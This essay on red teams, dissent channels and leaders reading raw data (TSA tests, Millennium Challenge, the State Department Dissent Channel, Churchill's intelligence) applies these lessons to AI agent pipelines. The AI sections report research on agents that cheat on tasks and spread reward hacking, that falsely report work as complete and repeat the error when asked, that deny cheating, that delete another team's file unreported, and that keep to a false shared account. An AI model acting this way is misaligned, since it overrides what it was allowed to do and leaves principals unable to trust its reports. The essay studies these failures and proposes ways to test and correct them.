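A red team's job is to find the missing fact once a critic has named it. A devil's advocate can argue that airport screeners would miss a hidden weapon, but a red team member hides one under his coat and joins the queue. How the screeners respond is a fact that no report had contained, and managers have to explain it even if they could have dismissed the argument.

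Even honest reporting could not have produced some of this evidence. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) reported that its screeners found 2,212 firearms in carry-on bags in 2014. Screeners could not report the guns they missed, because they didn't know those guns were there. The published count would also rise if more passengers brought guns, even if screeners got no better at finding them.

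### How a test can go wrong

A red team needs a mandate from somebody senior enough to let it embarrass the unit it tests. If the head of that unit gives the mandate, he can also withdraw it or ask for tests he expects it to pass. The mandate also defines what the team may attack. Some limits are there for safety, but managers can also exclude weak points they already know about.

The people being tested must not know when a test will happen, because screeners who expect a tester show their best work rather than their usual work. In 2007 a House subcommittee held a hearing on a 2006 message from TSA headquarters that warned airport security staff of possible tests and described the testers.

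The test has to resemble what a real adversary might try. Managers will call a test unrealistic if it is too ingenious, and passing one that is too crude means little. The team's written finding then goes up through the hierarchy like any other report, and officials can soften it or classify it so that few people read it. Even a finding that reaches the top intact may change nothing unless somebody has to say by a fixed date what will change, or why nothing will.

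### Sixty-seven of seventy

In 2015 undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general tried to carry mock explosives and banned weapons through airport checkpoints. ABC News reported on 1 June that they had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off an alarm, and the screener who then patted him down missed a fake bomb taped to his back.

The figure comes from a leak. The inspector general, John Roth, kept the results classified and gave no rate in public, but he told Congress in November 2015 that the equipment, the procedures and the screeners had all failed. Seventy attempts are too few to compare airports, but a sound system could not plausibly miss 67 of them by chance.

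The arrangement behind the tests was strong because the testers worked for an inspector outside the TSA who could report directly to Congress. By the time the story appeared, the secretary of homeland security, Jeh Johnson, had already received a briefing and ordered changes. He reassigned the agency's acting head the same day and had screeners retrained.

Findings from the TSA's own covert testers fared worse. In 2015 the agency set up a process for fixing system-wide weaknesses. *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the testers had submitted nine vulnerabilities and that the process had formally resolved none of them by September 2018. In some cases the TSA took up to seven months to decide which office was responsible. The process had no deadlines, so a finding could wait indefinitely without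 anyone rejecting it.

### A fleet sunk and refloated

Millennium Challenge was a war game that US Joint Forces Command held in July and August 2002 to try out new ideas about fighting with superior information. It cost about $250 million, involved some 13,500 people, and combined computer simulation with real troops and ships. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the red force, which defended a country in the Persian Gulf.

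When the American side sent an ultimatum, Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and struck first. He sent orders by motorcycle courier, which left the Americans no radio traffic to intercept, and then fired a mass of cruise missiles while small boats attacked the fleet. The simulated fleet lost 16 ships, including an aircraft carrier. In a real war, perhaps 20,000 people would have died.

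The controllers refloated the ships and started again. This time they told the red force to place air-defence radars where American aircraft could destroy them, and forbade it to shoot at the aircraft bringing in troops. Van Riper found that the exercise staff were also overruling his orders. He gave up command after six days, and the American side won. According to Micah Zenko's *Red Team* (2015), Van Riper wrote a critical report, which the command classified.

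Restarting the exercise is easier to defend than constraining the red force. Thousands of troops had come to practise for three weeks, which they could not do if the war ended in the first few days. The command's leaders denied that they had rigged the result, but its own final report conceded that the controllers had restricted the red force until the outcome was scripted. The exercise could still train soldiers under those conditions, but the victory was not evidence that the new ideas worked.

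The sinking is also weaker evidence than the checkpoint tests, because the testers faced real screeners, while the 16 ships sank in a computer model that may have overrated the missiles or underrated the ships' defences. Rerunning the attack with better assumptions would have helped to show whether it did.

### What gets a finding heeded

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed military red teams in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003). It concluded that red teams need a senior protector, an organisation that tolerates internal criticism, and plenty of contact with the people whose plans they attack. They fail when their members do not take the job seriously, when they lose their independence, or when they work too far from decision-makers. They also fail when they leak, because leaders stop trusting them.

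These judgements come from experience, not measurement, but they fit the two cases fairly well. Van Riper's red force worked for the command whose ideas it was testing, and nobody above that command protected it. The inspector general's testers had a protector in their own office. The leak is harder to fit in, because the inspector may have lost some trust over it, but it also made the failures public, which put pressure on the department to respond.

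A red team can have both secrecy and contact with the people it tests, though the two seem to conflict. It can keep the test secret until it is over, then work through the result with the people who failed, who often know best why they did.

### Planting a failure in a pipeline

In a pipeline of AI agents, a tester can deliberately cause a failure and see whether the principal learns of it. Guo and colleagues' broken-tool experiments did this with one agent and one user. To test a whole hierarchy, the tester has to follow the failure through every layer, including the person at the end.

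1. Choose failures that the principal would want to know about, such as a source file that will not open or a database that returns last year's figures. For each, write down in advance what a report must contain to count as disclosing it.
2. Plant one failure in a copy of the pipeline and leave the agents' usual instructions unchanged. Only the tester knows the answer.
3. Run the task. Check in the system's records that a worker agent really met the failure, and discard the run if none did.
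4. Save the worker's final report and the orchestrator's. Let the principal read what she normally reads, and then ask her what went wrong.
5. Compare each account with the known truth.
6. Repeat with other failures, and compute the share that arrives at each layer.
7. Run the same tasks with nothing planted, and count reports of failures that did not happen. Without this step, an orchestrator that attached a warning to everything would get a perfect score.

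Let N be the number of runs in which a worker met the planted failure. In W of these the worker disclosed it, in O of those W the orchestrator's report still contained it, and in P of those O the principal noticed it. The share that arrives is

P/N = (W/N) × (O/W) × (P/O).

The numbers below are invented.

| Stage | Failures remaining | Share passed on at this stage | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
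| A worker met the failure | 60 | – | 100% |
| The worker's report disclosed it | 42 | 70% | 70% |
| The orchestrator's report kept it | 21 | 50% | 35% |
| The principal noticed it | 18 | 86% | 30% |

The breakdown shows which remedy to try first. If the workers disclosed every failure but the orchestrator still dropped half, the principal would notice about 26 of the 60. If she instead read the workers' existing reports as attentively as she reads the summary, she would notice 36. The tester should separately count failures that a worker omitted but the orchestrator found on its own, since the formula leaves these out.

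Sixty runs give only a rough estimate. The standard error of a share p is √(p(1−p)/N), which here is about 6 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be from 18 to 42 per cent. Even if all 60 failures had arrived, the pipeline could still be losing about one in twenty.

Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and may then report more candidly, so planted failures should look like ordinary ones and good results deserve some suspicion.

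The tester also has to keep the planted failure from spreading. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automatic check. The 20,111 agents were built on six models and could see one another's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the example, 34 per cent still cheated. The habit also carried over to a new problem with an empty shared record. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen no one's work.

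Vaid studied cheating, not the reporting of broken tools. A file that will not open sets no bad example itself, but a worker may invent its contents, and other workers may see the invention and imitate it. The test should therefore run in a copy of the system, and the tester should delete the copy's shared files and memory afterwards, even after runs in which the orchestrator caught the fabrication.

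### Progress reports checked against the true stage

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, carried out much of this procedure for a single kind of report, an agent's claim that its work is finished. In 13 of the 17 widely used agent-building frameworks they surveyed, the work stops when the model signals that it is done. A false report of completion can therefore end the work as well as mislead the person who reads it.

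The researchers first had agents help simulated telephone customers with technical faults. Each message to a customer had to end with a tag for the stage of the task: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. Software found the true stage by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the system and reading the system's state, before anyone looked at the agent's tag. The state is the same whether an agent is still gathering information or ready to act, so either tag counted as correct before the agent had acted. The table shows how often four successive OpenAI models tagged the stage correctly.

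| Model | Before acting | Partly done | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

The two newer models put some or all of their replies in a format that the scoring program rejected. The table shows their results after the researchers removed that formatting. Without this change, GPT-6 Astra would have scored zero at every stage. A supervising program with the same format rule would have rejected all of the model's accurate reports.

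Most of the errors understated progress. In the five models that did worst in the middle of a task, between 82 and 90 per cent of their readable wrong tags there named a stage the task had already passed. The rest claimed completion too early. GPT-6 Astra's errors at the end of a task also understated progress, by describing finished work as unfinished. Part of this may be due to how completion was defined, since some tasks correctly ended with handing the customer to a human, and an agent could reasonably hesitate to call that completed.

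False completion became common when the researchers changed the agent's circumstances. They wrote short scripts in which an agent had finished only the first of two steps, such as moving a meeting but not yet telling the participants. In one version, the agent still had the tool for the second step. In the other, the researchers removed the tool and added a note that another system would handle the step. The task was equally unfinished in both, and the instructions defined "completed" to mean that the task was finished.

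Across nine models, the share of checkpoints at which the agent falsely reported completion rose from 6.2 per cent in the first version to 64.4 per cent in the second. It rose in every model, by 9 to 88 percentage points. Agents also reported more often in the second version, at 76 per cent of checkpoints instead of 31, but this explains only part of the change, because the share of reports that falsely claimed completion also rose, from about 20 per cent to 85 per cent.

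An agent that reported the task complete might have meant only that it had nothing left to do. Wang and colleagues accept this reading, which makes the agent look better but doesn't help the principal, whose participants still don't know that the meeting has moved. In a follow-up with eight models, the researchers tested taking away the tool and assigning the step elsewhere separately, and each change made false reports of completion more common.

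Orchestrators routinely assign the steps of a task to different workers. If each worker reports "completed" when its own part is over, an orchestrator that merges the reports may conclude that the whole task is done, although no worker has taken on the last step. A tester would therefore do well to plant failures at hand-offs, for example by removing the worker that was supposed to send the invitations.

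When the researchers directly asked agents that had wrongly reported completion about the stage, all 820 answers repeated the error. Agents that had only left out the tag answered the same question correctly 98 per cent of the time, although all of these cases were at the same early stage. A principal who asks whether the work is really finished may therefore recover a missing report, but she should not expect to correct a false one.

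The 64 per cent rate comes from one deliberately awkward situation. In a separate trial of eight models on whole tasks, premature claims of completion ended only 1.6 per cent of the runs in which the software relied on the models' tags. Another 22.7 per cent stopped early because the agent had left the tag out. Wang and colleagues had no orchestrator or human reader, so they measured only the first loss in the chain.

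### An outside test of cheating

A principal can also consult tests someone else has run. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, publishes results for 17 safety benchmarks. The reward hacking benchmark tests 20 models as agents on ordinary tasks that they can complete by cheating, and reports the share of runs in which each cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan does not publish the test items, so that they stay out of training data. This serves the same purpose as keeping a checkpoint test secret.

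*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, and two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, in 8.0 and 18.6 per cent. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8 per cent. Small differences mean little, because the 4.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 has a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it some reason to be lenient, though it has a written policy on conflicts of interest and publishes its data.

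The tracker's figure describes what agents did, not what they told anyone. The two can go together: in one example that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store, deleted a large file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it. If an agent cheats in a share c of its runs and discloses a share d of its cheats, it leaves the principal with an undisclosed cheat in

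c × (1 − d)

of all runs. With c at 62.8 per cent, an agent would have to disclose about 99 of every 100 cheats to leave as few hidden as an agent that cheats in 0.8 per cent of runs and discloses nothing. Choosing a model that seldom cheats is thus likely to do more for the principal than coaxing confessions out of one that often does.

There is less evidence on d, and it is not encouraging. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and all cheated. Most did not admit it when asked.

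To measure d properly, a tester has to know about each cheat without relying on the agent's answer. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds loopholes into a set of programming and computer-administration tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. It measures how often models cheat and whether warnings in the prompt deter them. A tester could run the same tasks with an orchestrator between the agent and the principal, then count how many of the detected cheats appear in the report the principal reads.

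## Formal channels for dissent

A dissent channel obliges senior officials to reply, whereas a leader can ignore a red team's finding. The best-known example is the US State Department's Dissent Channel, which dates from the early 1970s.

### Who may write and who must answer

The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), a chapter of its Foreign Affairs Manual, sets out the procedure for dissent. Only American citizens working for the department or a related agency, such as USAID, the foreign aid agency, may use the channel. Contractors, retired diplomats and foreign citizens may not. In 2017 the department had about 25,000 diplomats and civil servants and 50,400 locally employed staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017). Most local staff are citizens of the countries where they work, so many of the people who know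 those countries best cannot use the channel.

A message sent through the State Department's Dissent Channel must concern substantive foreign policy. Its author should have tried the ordinary routes first but needs nobody's approval to send it. An ambassador who is given a message must have it sent promptly, even if he disagrees with it. In Washington it goes to the Policy Planning Staff, the secretary of state's strategy office, which immediately copies it to the secretary, three other senior officials and the chair of the Open Forum, an association of officers that promotes alternative views. The staff must acknowledge the message within two working days and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. The Open Forum's chair must approve the reply.

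The standard format begins with the author's name, so the channel is confidential but not anonymous. Officials who retaliate, or who reveal the author or the contents to unauthorised people, face discipline up to dismissal and, in rare cases, prosecution. Supervisors may not hold a message against its author in a performance report, and the inspector general investigates complaints. These protections are strong on paper, but they help less when an ambassador chooses someone else for his next staff.

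Unlike the inspector general's position, which is based on an act of Congress, the Dissent Channel depends on the secretary's authority to manage the department. The secretary can therefore rewrite the rules of a channel that exists to challenge the secretary's policies.

### Vietnam and Dacca

The State Department's dissent channel grew out of the Vietnam War. Lars Hydle, a young officer at the embassy in Saigon in 1967, recalled that his superiors "continually massaged" reports to make the South Vietnamese government look better, as the former diplomat Harry Kopp recounts in an essay on dissent. In 1970 about 250 State Department employees signed a statement to Secretary William Rogers opposing American military action in Cambodia. President Richard Nixon telephoned a senior official in the middle of the night and demanded that he fire the signers, according to Berndt and Holzer's history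 of the channel in The Foreign Service Journal (2023), but the department kept them.

In February 1971 the US State Department gave officers the right to submit a dissenting statement without penalty, but did not specify where to send one or who had to reply. When the first detailed instructions came out that November, the chair of the Open Forum objected that they did not oblige the department to act. The forum asked for an office that would respond to each dissent's recommendations, and in April 1972 the department gave the job to the Policy Planning Staff.

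The channel fixed only part of what had gone wrong in Saigon. Hydle objected to his superiors softening facts, but the channel is for disagreements about policy. If superiors remove bad news from an officer's report, the officer can use the channel only by presenting the complaint as a policy dispute.

American diplomats in Dacca, then in East Pakistan, had used the new right to dissent before the procedure was complete. In March 1971 the Pakistani army began killing Bengalis there. In several cables, the consul general, Archer Blood, described the killings and urged Washington to condemn them. On 6 April his staff sent a formal dissent, which he endorsed but did not sign. The Congressional Research Service counts 20 signers, but Berndt and Holzer count seven.

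Neither Blood nor Rogers knew that Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, was using Pakistan as a secret go-between with China. A candid reply would have revealed that secret. The policy stayed the same, and the administration recalled Blood, whose career never recovered. But one signer, Howard Schaffer, still became ambassador to Bangladesh in 1984.

### What later messages achieved

| Message | What the authors wanted | What followed |
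|---|---|---|
| Dacca, 1971 | American action against the killings | No change in policy |
| Bosnia, 1992 | Stronger American action in the war | A peace agreement three years later, for which some credit the message |
| Syria, 2016 | A more forceful military role | No visible change |
| Travel ban, 2017 | An alternative to barring travellers from seven mostly Muslim countries | No visible change |
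| Kabul, 2021 | Faster preparations to evacuate | The Afghan government fell a month later |
| USAID, 2025 | An end to the dismantling of the agency | The dismantling went ahead |

The Congressional Research Service thinks only one of the first four messages, the Bosnian one, may have affected policy. The evidence for this is weak, because the message leaked and the war went on for three more years, which gave the government many other reasons to change course.

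The Kabul message shows how a reply can arrive on time and still be useless. According to press reports, 23 diplomats at the embassy warned on 13 July 2021 that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. It fell on 15 August, before 30 working days had passed. Secretary Antony Blinken praised the channel to a Senate committee that year, saying he had factored what he read into his thinking and actions. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats (2024), in a memo defending the withdrawal, stress that his department began evacuation flights in July, but the timing does not show that the message prompted the flights.

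In March 2025 more than 700 officials signed a cable asking Secretary Marco Rubio to stop dismantling USAID and restore foreign aid, according to The Bulwark's *Hundreds of State Dept. Officials Sign Dissent Cable*. The American Foreign Service Association, the diplomats' union, later gave ten of its authors an award. One of them, Andrea Capellán, said the secretary had publicly denied the cable's existence (The Foreign Service Journal, 2026). The award citation credits the cable with prompting inquiries in Congress. Another author, Eric Burkett, was proud of it "no matter how fruitless it appears to have been".

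Confidentiality makes such a denial easy. The department must send authors an acknowledgement, but they would break the rules by publishing it. A public count of messages received, without names or contents, would give outsiders something to check.

The channel has survived the dispute, at least formally, since the State Department's rules on public statements exempt views sent through it from review. Changes to such rules have become harder to follow. In autumn 2026 the association explained in The Foreign Service Journal that it had been tracking revisions to the manual on its own since early 2025, in the absence of official consultations.

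### Answering without acting

The duty to reply ensures that a message arrives and that someone records why the department disagrees. But the historian Gurman (2011) argues that the channel has had little effect on foreign policy and has largely served to contain dissent, because diplomats who might have protested in public write a confidential memo instead. A diplomat who resigned over the Iraq war made a similar complaint in The Foreign Service Journal (2013), describing a system that lets dissenters vent their frustration as long as they keep it inside the department.

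Berndt and Holzer disagree, reporting that dissent messages have led officials to adapt, delay or review policies, and that some of the writers have met the secretary. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the department keeps most of the files classified. But the public record probably makes the channel look weaker than it is. The messages that leak tend to concern policies a president has already publicly committed to, which are the hardest to change, while a successful objection to a minor sanctions rule would not make the news.

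The reply also has a weakness, since the secretary's own staff write it about the secretary's policy. The procedure's only check on them is the Open Forum's chair.

Demanding a decision can strengthen the duty. In the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service*, written in the 1980s, an official who oversaw relations with one country admitted that he did not read embassy cables when he was busy. He thought a memo made a difference when it required a policymaker to tick yes or no. A dissent that ends with a specific recommendation and boxes for yes and no is harder to answer with a polite, noncommittal reply.

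Another way to make officials take dissent seriously is to let outsiders judge their replies later. When Congress asked for the Kabul cable, a former diplomat argued in Just Security's *The State Department Should Provide Congress the Dissent Channel Cable* that officials would take dissent more seriously if they might have to explain why they had dismissed it. The usual objection is that dissenters will stop writing if politicians can read their messages. He replied that the names could stay secret, and that people who circulate a draft for signatures evidently don't mind publicity. The second point is weaker because it doesn't apply to people who write alone. The department let committee members read the cable only after their chairman had threatened Blinken with contempt, and it did not release the cable.

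### Channels that force a decision

After the loss of Columbia, NASA created a procedure that lets an engineer request a formal dissent and get a decision on it. Both sides write down the facts and their positions together and take them to the next manager up, and the dissenter can appeal as far as the head of the agency. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety recorded their opposition to launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still break off its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them and explained that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery's safe return does not prove him right, but he knew of their objections when he decided, whereas Rodney Rocha never sent his e-mail about Columbia.

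At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a small panel assesses a dissent filed as a "differing professional opinion", and one panel member comes from a list that the dissenter proposes. A senior manager still decides, but only after reading the panel's report.

American intelligence agencies print their disagreements in their national estimates. In an October 2002 estimate, most agencies concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, but the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that the evidence did not make a compelling case. Anyone who read the classified text saw both views. The public version, released that month, reduced a related dispute over aluminium tubes to a remark that some specialists thought the tubes were probably for conventional weapons, without naming an agency or giving reasons. A dissent printed in the full text can still be weakened when someone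 summarises it.

### What a quiet channel means

Diplomats sent 75 messages in the four years of the Carter administration, about 19 a year, and 84 in the twelve years under Reagan and the elder Bush, or seven a year. From 1994 to 2010 the average was about six, with a low of one in both 2002 and 2008, according to figures in The Foreign Service Journal (2011). The early totals are slightly inflated because about 50 of the first 200 messages concerned matters such as housing allowances, which the 1998 rules exclude.

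The number of messages depends on how many people seriously disagree and on what share of them write. The department receives 20 messages if 200 people disagree and one in ten writes separately, or if 2,000 disagree and one in a hundred does. The drop after Carter could therefore reflect more agreement or less trust, and the count alone is not enough to determine which.

Berndt and Holzer attribute the low count of formal dissents to the fact that most dissent at the State Department takes place in memos, meetings and conversations, where they think it belongs. That is probably true in ordinary times, but frightened employees would also file few formal dissents, so a few years of low counts would not be reassuring under recent conditions. CBS News' *Shrinking of diplomatic ranks has weakened U.S. overseas influence, report says* (2026) reports that the senior ranks of the Foreign Service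 shrank from about 1,200 people in January 2025 to 725 in October 2026. In December 2026, the former ambassador Bob Cekuta said in a post by The Steady State (2026), a Substack publication, that diplomats "now feel afraid to tell Washington the truth".

Heavy use is also hard to interpret. About 1,000 people signed the message against the 2017 travel ban, but it counts as one message. White House spokesman Sean Spicer responded that the signers "should either get with the program, or they can go". Kopp argues that a memo with that many signatures is sure to leak and becomes a petition to the public. A secretary would learn more from an anonymous survey than from the number of messages or signatures, if the survey asked employees whether they had held back a serious objection in the past year and why.

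### Agents that keep to a false story

An AI agent may fail to disagree when it should, even though it cannot be posted somewhere unpleasant for disagreeing. Rohit Krishnan's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* (Strange Loop Canon, 2026) describes an experiment on this. Five agents ran a simulated service company, one each for operations, finance, customer relations, engineering and risk. An important customer had an outage, and the company would owe it a credit and a review if the outage lasted too long. Evidence about the cause arrived in stages, and in the fifth round all five agents could see the decisive facts.

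By then the finance agent had already written about "release timing" without mentioning the real cause, which was the decision to hold an approval. The engineering agent worked from that line and also omitted the decision, and the operations agent then updated the work order to match. The agents kept to the old account in five more reports after the fifth round. The billing system ended up with the outage clock stopped, although the outage had lasted long enough to trigger the credit. The agents' own written reasons contradicted that entry.

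A single agent given the same scenario did not drift. Pressure from the simulated leadership made no apparent difference, so fear of the boss is unlikely to explain the drift. Krishnan thinks each agent trimmed the facts to fit its role, and none went beyond its job description to correct the overall account.

Krishnan's essay doesn't name the models or give the number of runs, and he found this scenario only after several others had failed to mislead the agents. His result therefore shows that the failure can happen, but not how often. In some of the scenarios that didn't mislead them, the prompts told agents to read carefully and revise stale explanations. In others, every agent could see the same lasting memo. Krishnan removed these features because they made the test too easy, but a developer who wants accurate records should include them.

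Other work from 2026 makes his result easier to believe. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, also warn that agents trained well individually can act badly as a group. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes how a falsehood can outlast its inventors when an honest agent believes it and publishes a supporting article, which another agent later finds in a search.

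A dissent channel would have helped Krishnan's company only if one of the agents had noticed the conflict. *EAIR* (2026), a set of experiments in simulated firms, suggests that agents may not look. Reviewer agents opened fewer evidence records when a powerful vice-president was involved than when an intern was, and then made more errors about who was to blame, both in public and in private. Because their private conclusions were also worse, a confidential form would have repeated the errors. It would have helped if the agents had deferred only in public.

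### A dissent field the orchestrator cannot edit

The agent counterpart of the Dissent Channel is a field in each worker agent's report where the worker can disagree with the current record or plan. To deal with the problem in Krishnan's company, the software should prompt the worker to fill in this field again whenever important evidence arrives, not only when the worker finishes.

| Step | Who does it | Rule |
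|---|---|---|
| State a position | Worker agent | Choose "disagree", "no disagreement" or "could not check" |
| Give the evidence | Worker agent | Quote a record, which the software compares with the original |
| Deliver the field | Software | Copy it unchanged into the final report, and list workers that nobody asked |
| Reply | Orchestrator | Correct the report, or reject the objection and quote evidence for doing so |
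| Settle a rejected objection | Principal, or a reviewer she names | Decide before any step that cannot be undone |

The software has to put the dissent field in the final report itself, because dissent in a separate appendix would be lost when an orchestrator summarised it, as the 2002 dissents were. It should include the worker's evidence as well as a tally of positions, since orchestrators can follow a weak majority.

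*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a case that shows the need to list the workers that nobody asked. An agent coordinating a sales decision reported that the matter was pending because several colleagues, including a marketing agent, had issued no record. None of its four messages had gone to the marketing agent. Without the list, a principal could mistake that kind of silence for consent.

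The orchestrator replies first because it has the most information about the task. But it is also defending its own summary, much as the Policy Planning Staff defend the secretary's policy, so someone else has to review any dissent it rejects. The software should choose a reviewer, human or AI, with access to the relevant material. In one of *EAIR*'s simulated workflows, 149 of 240 contract reviews (62 per cent) were routed away from the reviewer who had access to the relevant policy. The deadline for a reply should depend on the action at stake, because a reply within 60 working days would have been too late in Kabul.

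An objection should not block the work automatically. In *Frontier Autolab* (2026), a simulation of firms over fifty years, a critic agent with rigid numerical thresholds left its firm unable to act. If an objection pauses only the irreversible steps, other work can continue, though an agent that objected to everything could still cause long delays.

Preserving a disagreement does not settle it either. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* describes another case, in which two agents investigating a suspected insider finished with incompatible records. That run scored 0.35, while a negotiation in which the two sides' records agreed scored 1.0. Whoever settles an objection therefore needs to correct the shared record too. Reid and colleagues recommend tagging every change to a shared file with who made it and the evidence for it, which would let a reviewer trace a false entry to its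 source.

Some systems go further and do not let agents write the official record. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) tested this by feeding agents false testimony. Agents told to trust the source believed the testimony and acted on it, but it never entered the record, because a separate part of the system decided what had happened. This protects the principal who reads the record, but the agents continued to believe the falsehood, so their work still suffered.

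Worker agents also need some protection from reprisal, even though they have no careers to damage. If developers train them on ratings that fall whenever a report contains an objection, the agents will learn to choose "no disagreement". The State Department bans any mention of dissent in performance reports, and developers can do the equivalent by hiding the disagreement field from the person or model that grades the answer.

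### Empty objections

A form can include a compulsory field for objections without requiring an objection every time. If it does require one, each worker becomes a devil's advocate, and readers will learn to skip what it writes. Language models are good at producing noncommittal sentences such as "further verification may be advisable".

Suppose 100 reports include five with a real disagreement. If every worker must object, the principal has to read 100 objections, 95 of them empty. If workers may instead choose "no disagreement" and must quote evidence when they object, perhaps four of the real objections would still be raised, along with five empty ones. She would have only nine to read, but she would miss one real disagreement. These numbers are invented, and the loss could be much larger if the evidence rule is too strict, because a worker may have good reason to doubt a result without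 a line in the record that proves it wrong. The "could not check" option lets it record that doubt, and the software can show the principal those answers in a separate list.

Neither Krishnan's experiment nor *EAIR* tested such a field, but a developer can test one with planted failures, as in red teaming. The developer would give one worker evidence that contradicts the shared record, and would measure the rate of empty objections in runs with nothing planted. The developer would then know how many objections there should have been, which a secretary of state cannot know when the Dissent Channel is quiet.

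## Leaders who read the raw data themselves

A leader who cannot tell what silence means can read the raw data herself. In the seal example, the test log shows one failure in ten trials, whatever her managers wrote afterwards. Reading the log lets her see the result without the softening added by middle managers. She can also see what the first report left out, as long as the log existed before that report was written. But she cannot see evidence that nobody collected, and she has to interpret the data herself, usually knowing less about the subject than the people she has bypassed.

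Some leaders read original records, such as test logs, letters or intercepted messages, and others go to see the work in person. A leader can also have a small personal staff collect the underlying figures and recompute the totals. Such a staff resembles an inspector's office, except that it answers only to the leader and publishes nothing.

A leader with little time can check whether her summaries are honest by reading a random sample of the original reports. Suppose she compares ten originals a week with their summaries. If her staff soften one report in five, she has an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of finding at least one softened report each week. If they soften only one in fifty, the chance falls to 18 per cent, so she can miss a rare but serious omission for months.

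The skill to interpret raw data is harder to acquire. Original documents are usually written for colleagues who know the background, so a leader reading them needs that background too. The leader also needs a sense of what is missing from the file, which people mostly acquire by working in the field for years.

### Churchill and the locked boxes

Winston Churchill disliked digests. In August 1940, three months after becoming British prime minister, he told his defence office that he did not want the intelligence authorities to sift reports for him. His aide Desmond Morton was to see everything and pass on the important reports in their original form. Churchill also received German Enigma messages decrypted by codebreakers at Bletchley Park. *Churchill and Intelligence* (Gilbert, 2010) describes how these reached him in locked buff boxes to which he alone had the key.

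The boxes mostly held translated summaries with Bletchley's assessments, and sometimes an actual text, so they were less raw than the legend suggests. Somebody had to choose what went in, since there were too many decrypts to include them all. *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992) reports that a single Italian shipping cipher yielded 600 in July 1941 and 4,000 in July 1942. Even the selection was demanding to read. One file from August 1942, as History Commons describes it, included German fuel stocks in North Africa, Italian casualties since May and reconnaissance orders for the Caucasus.

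Churchill's best-known success as a reader of raw intelligence came in March 1941. Yugoslavia had just signed a pact with Germany, and decrypts showed three of Germany's five armoured divisions in Romania starting to move towards southern Poland. When a coup in Belgrade overturned the pact, Germany cancelled the move. Churchill asked why the tanks had been going to Poland, and in a letter of 30 March that Gilbert (2011) reproduces, he told his foreign secretary that the orders revealed large plans to the east as well as the south-east. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which produced the British services' agreed view, did not conclude that Hitler had decided to attack the Soviet Union until 12 June, ten days before the invasion.

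Churchill wrote in his memoirs that he "preferred to see the originals" rather than rely on collective wisdom, and this case supports him. But memoirs are unlikely to record their author's misreadings. In April 1942 a decrypted German message cited a "particularly reliable source" on the plans of the British command in Cairo. Churchill wanted his general there to attack sooner, and the message confirmed his fear that June would be too late. New Lines Magazine's *The Espionage That Won and Almost Lost the War at El Alamein* points out that he failed to ask how the source knew British plans. Someone at Bletchley had the job of asking such questions. Hinsley records that the Germans were reading the cipher of the American military attaché in Cairo that spring.

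Passing originals to a commander can go wrong too. Before German paratroops landed on Crete in May 1941, Churchill wanted General Bernard Freyberg, who was defending the island, to see the "actual texts" of decrypted messages. Gilbert says Freyberg could not use them properly because the secret service had told him not to act on a decrypt without a second source. Friends of the Intelligence Corps Museum's *SIGINT successes and failures* puts more of the blame on Freyberg, who misread one message as a warning that an invasion fleet was heading straight for him. Both accounts may be right. A good summary could have made that message clear, but Freyberg would still have needed a second source before acting on it.

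Churchill also went to see Bletchley for himself, on 6 September 1941. Six weeks later, four of its codebreakers, including Alan Turing, wrote to him directly to say they were short of staff and machines, and one of them carried the letter to Downing Street. Churchill ordered his defence office to give them all they wanted, and by 18 November the head of the secret service reported that he was taking every possible measure. The secret service head also rebuked one of the four for wasting fifteen minutes of the prime minister's time.

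People probably find it easier to write to a leader who has visited their building, although the visit did not uncover the shortage and cannot be shown to have prompted the letter. Visits are less useful as evidence, because a leader sees one place on one day, and hosts who know she is coming can choose what she sees.

### What the bombers' cameras showed

Churchill relied for figures on the physicist Frederick Lindemann, who became Lord Cherwell in 1941. Lindemann ran the Prime Minister's Statistical Section, which had a staff of roughly twenty, including several economists. The Centre for Scientific Archives' catalogue of his papers, *LINDEMANN FREDERICK ALEXANDER Vol2* (2024), describes the section as an independent department outside the normal machinery of government. The section began while Churchill was running the navy, and its duties then included reading every cabinet paper on economic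 matters and pointing out what he might want to take up.

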